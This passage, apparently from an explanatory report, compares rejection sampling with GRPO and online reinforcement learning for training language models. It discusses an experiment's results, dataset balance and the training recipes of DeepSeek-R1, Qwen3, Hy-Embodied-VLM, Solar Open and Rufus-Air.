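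Most of GRPO's gain on the mixed problems came from the hard ones, which gave rejection sampling few correct responses to train on. About a third of the mixed training problems were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct responses. In 192 samples, the model produces about 173 correct responses to a problem it solves 90% of the time, but about 10 to one it solves 5% of the time. Keeping at most eight correct responses per problem would give the two problems nearly equal weight. Chaudhry didn't test such a limit, so part of the gap between the two methods may come from the unbalanced dataset.

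Three rounds of rejection sampling on the 73 problems, each using new samples from the latest model, reached 70.1%, closing 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap between rejection sampling and GRPO. This is weak evidence that new samples help, because running the same evaluation on another machine could change a score by up to 2.3 points. The remaining gap may come from GRPO's use of wrong responses, its much more frequent sampling or its higher learning rate, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

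GRPO made the model more reliable without widening the range of problems it could solve. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the base model solved 98.0% of them at least once, and the GRPO models solved 95.7% to 96.7%.

These results don't contradict those of Xiong and colleagues, because the models were trained differently. Xiong's policy generated new samples throughout training from about 860,000 problems, while Chaudhry's model trained repeatedly on one batch of samples from at most 100 problems. Xiong's study covers only mathematics, and Chaudhry's covers only one artificial task with one small model.

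### Between rounds of reinforcement learning

Some developers use rejection sampling together with online reinforcement learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with SFT and then reinforcement learning, used rejection sampling to select responses from the resulting model, ran SFT on those responses, and finished with more reinforcement learning. Qwen3's largest models were trained in a similar order.

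*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model that works with images and text, follows DeepSeek in placing rejection sampling between two rounds of reinforcement learning. According to the paper, reinforcement learning improves reasoning, but using it to extend reasoning to many tasks takes a lot of resources. After the first round, the developers therefore had the model write out its reasoning for a broad set of questions that previously had only short answers. They kept responses that passed the check used in reinforcement learning and other filters, and trained a fresh copy of the pre-trained model on them, which then entered the second round.

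A model trained from a fresh copy takes from the first round only what the selected responses contain, so it doesn't inherit any damage to skills that those responses don't involve. The responses can also be reused to train later models. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes adding successful responses from preliminary reinforcement learning runs to the SFT data for Solar Open, another language model.

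A strong recipe can do without a rejection-sampling stage. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an open recipe from Amazon that begins with SFT on nine million public examples and continues through seven more stages, none of which is a rejection-sampling stage. The resulting model beat the official assistant built on the same base model on all but one of the reported benchmarks. However, the public examples included responses from DeepSeek-R1 and other reasoning models, so Chang and colleagues didn't need to collect such responses from a model of their own.

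### Conditions that favour it

The evidence for rejection sampling is strongest when a program can check the answers and the model solves the problems some of the time. Limiting the number of solutions per problem and including solutions from several models also help. A developer who can run online reinforcement learning has little reason to rely on a single batch of samples, but the separate steps of rejection sampling are easier to run on modest equipment and produce a dataset that can train other models.

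For open-ended requests, rejection sampling is worthwhile only if the selected responses are better than the ones they would replace. A developer can check this before generating a full dataset by asking people to compare the judge's choice with the existing answer on a few hundred prompts. If people usually prefer the existing answer, improving the judge is likely to help more than drawing more samples. Switching from the weaker to the better of the two Qwen reward models would improve the response chosen from ten samples by almost 0.5 standard deviations, while tripling the number of samples with the weaker model would add only about 0.2.
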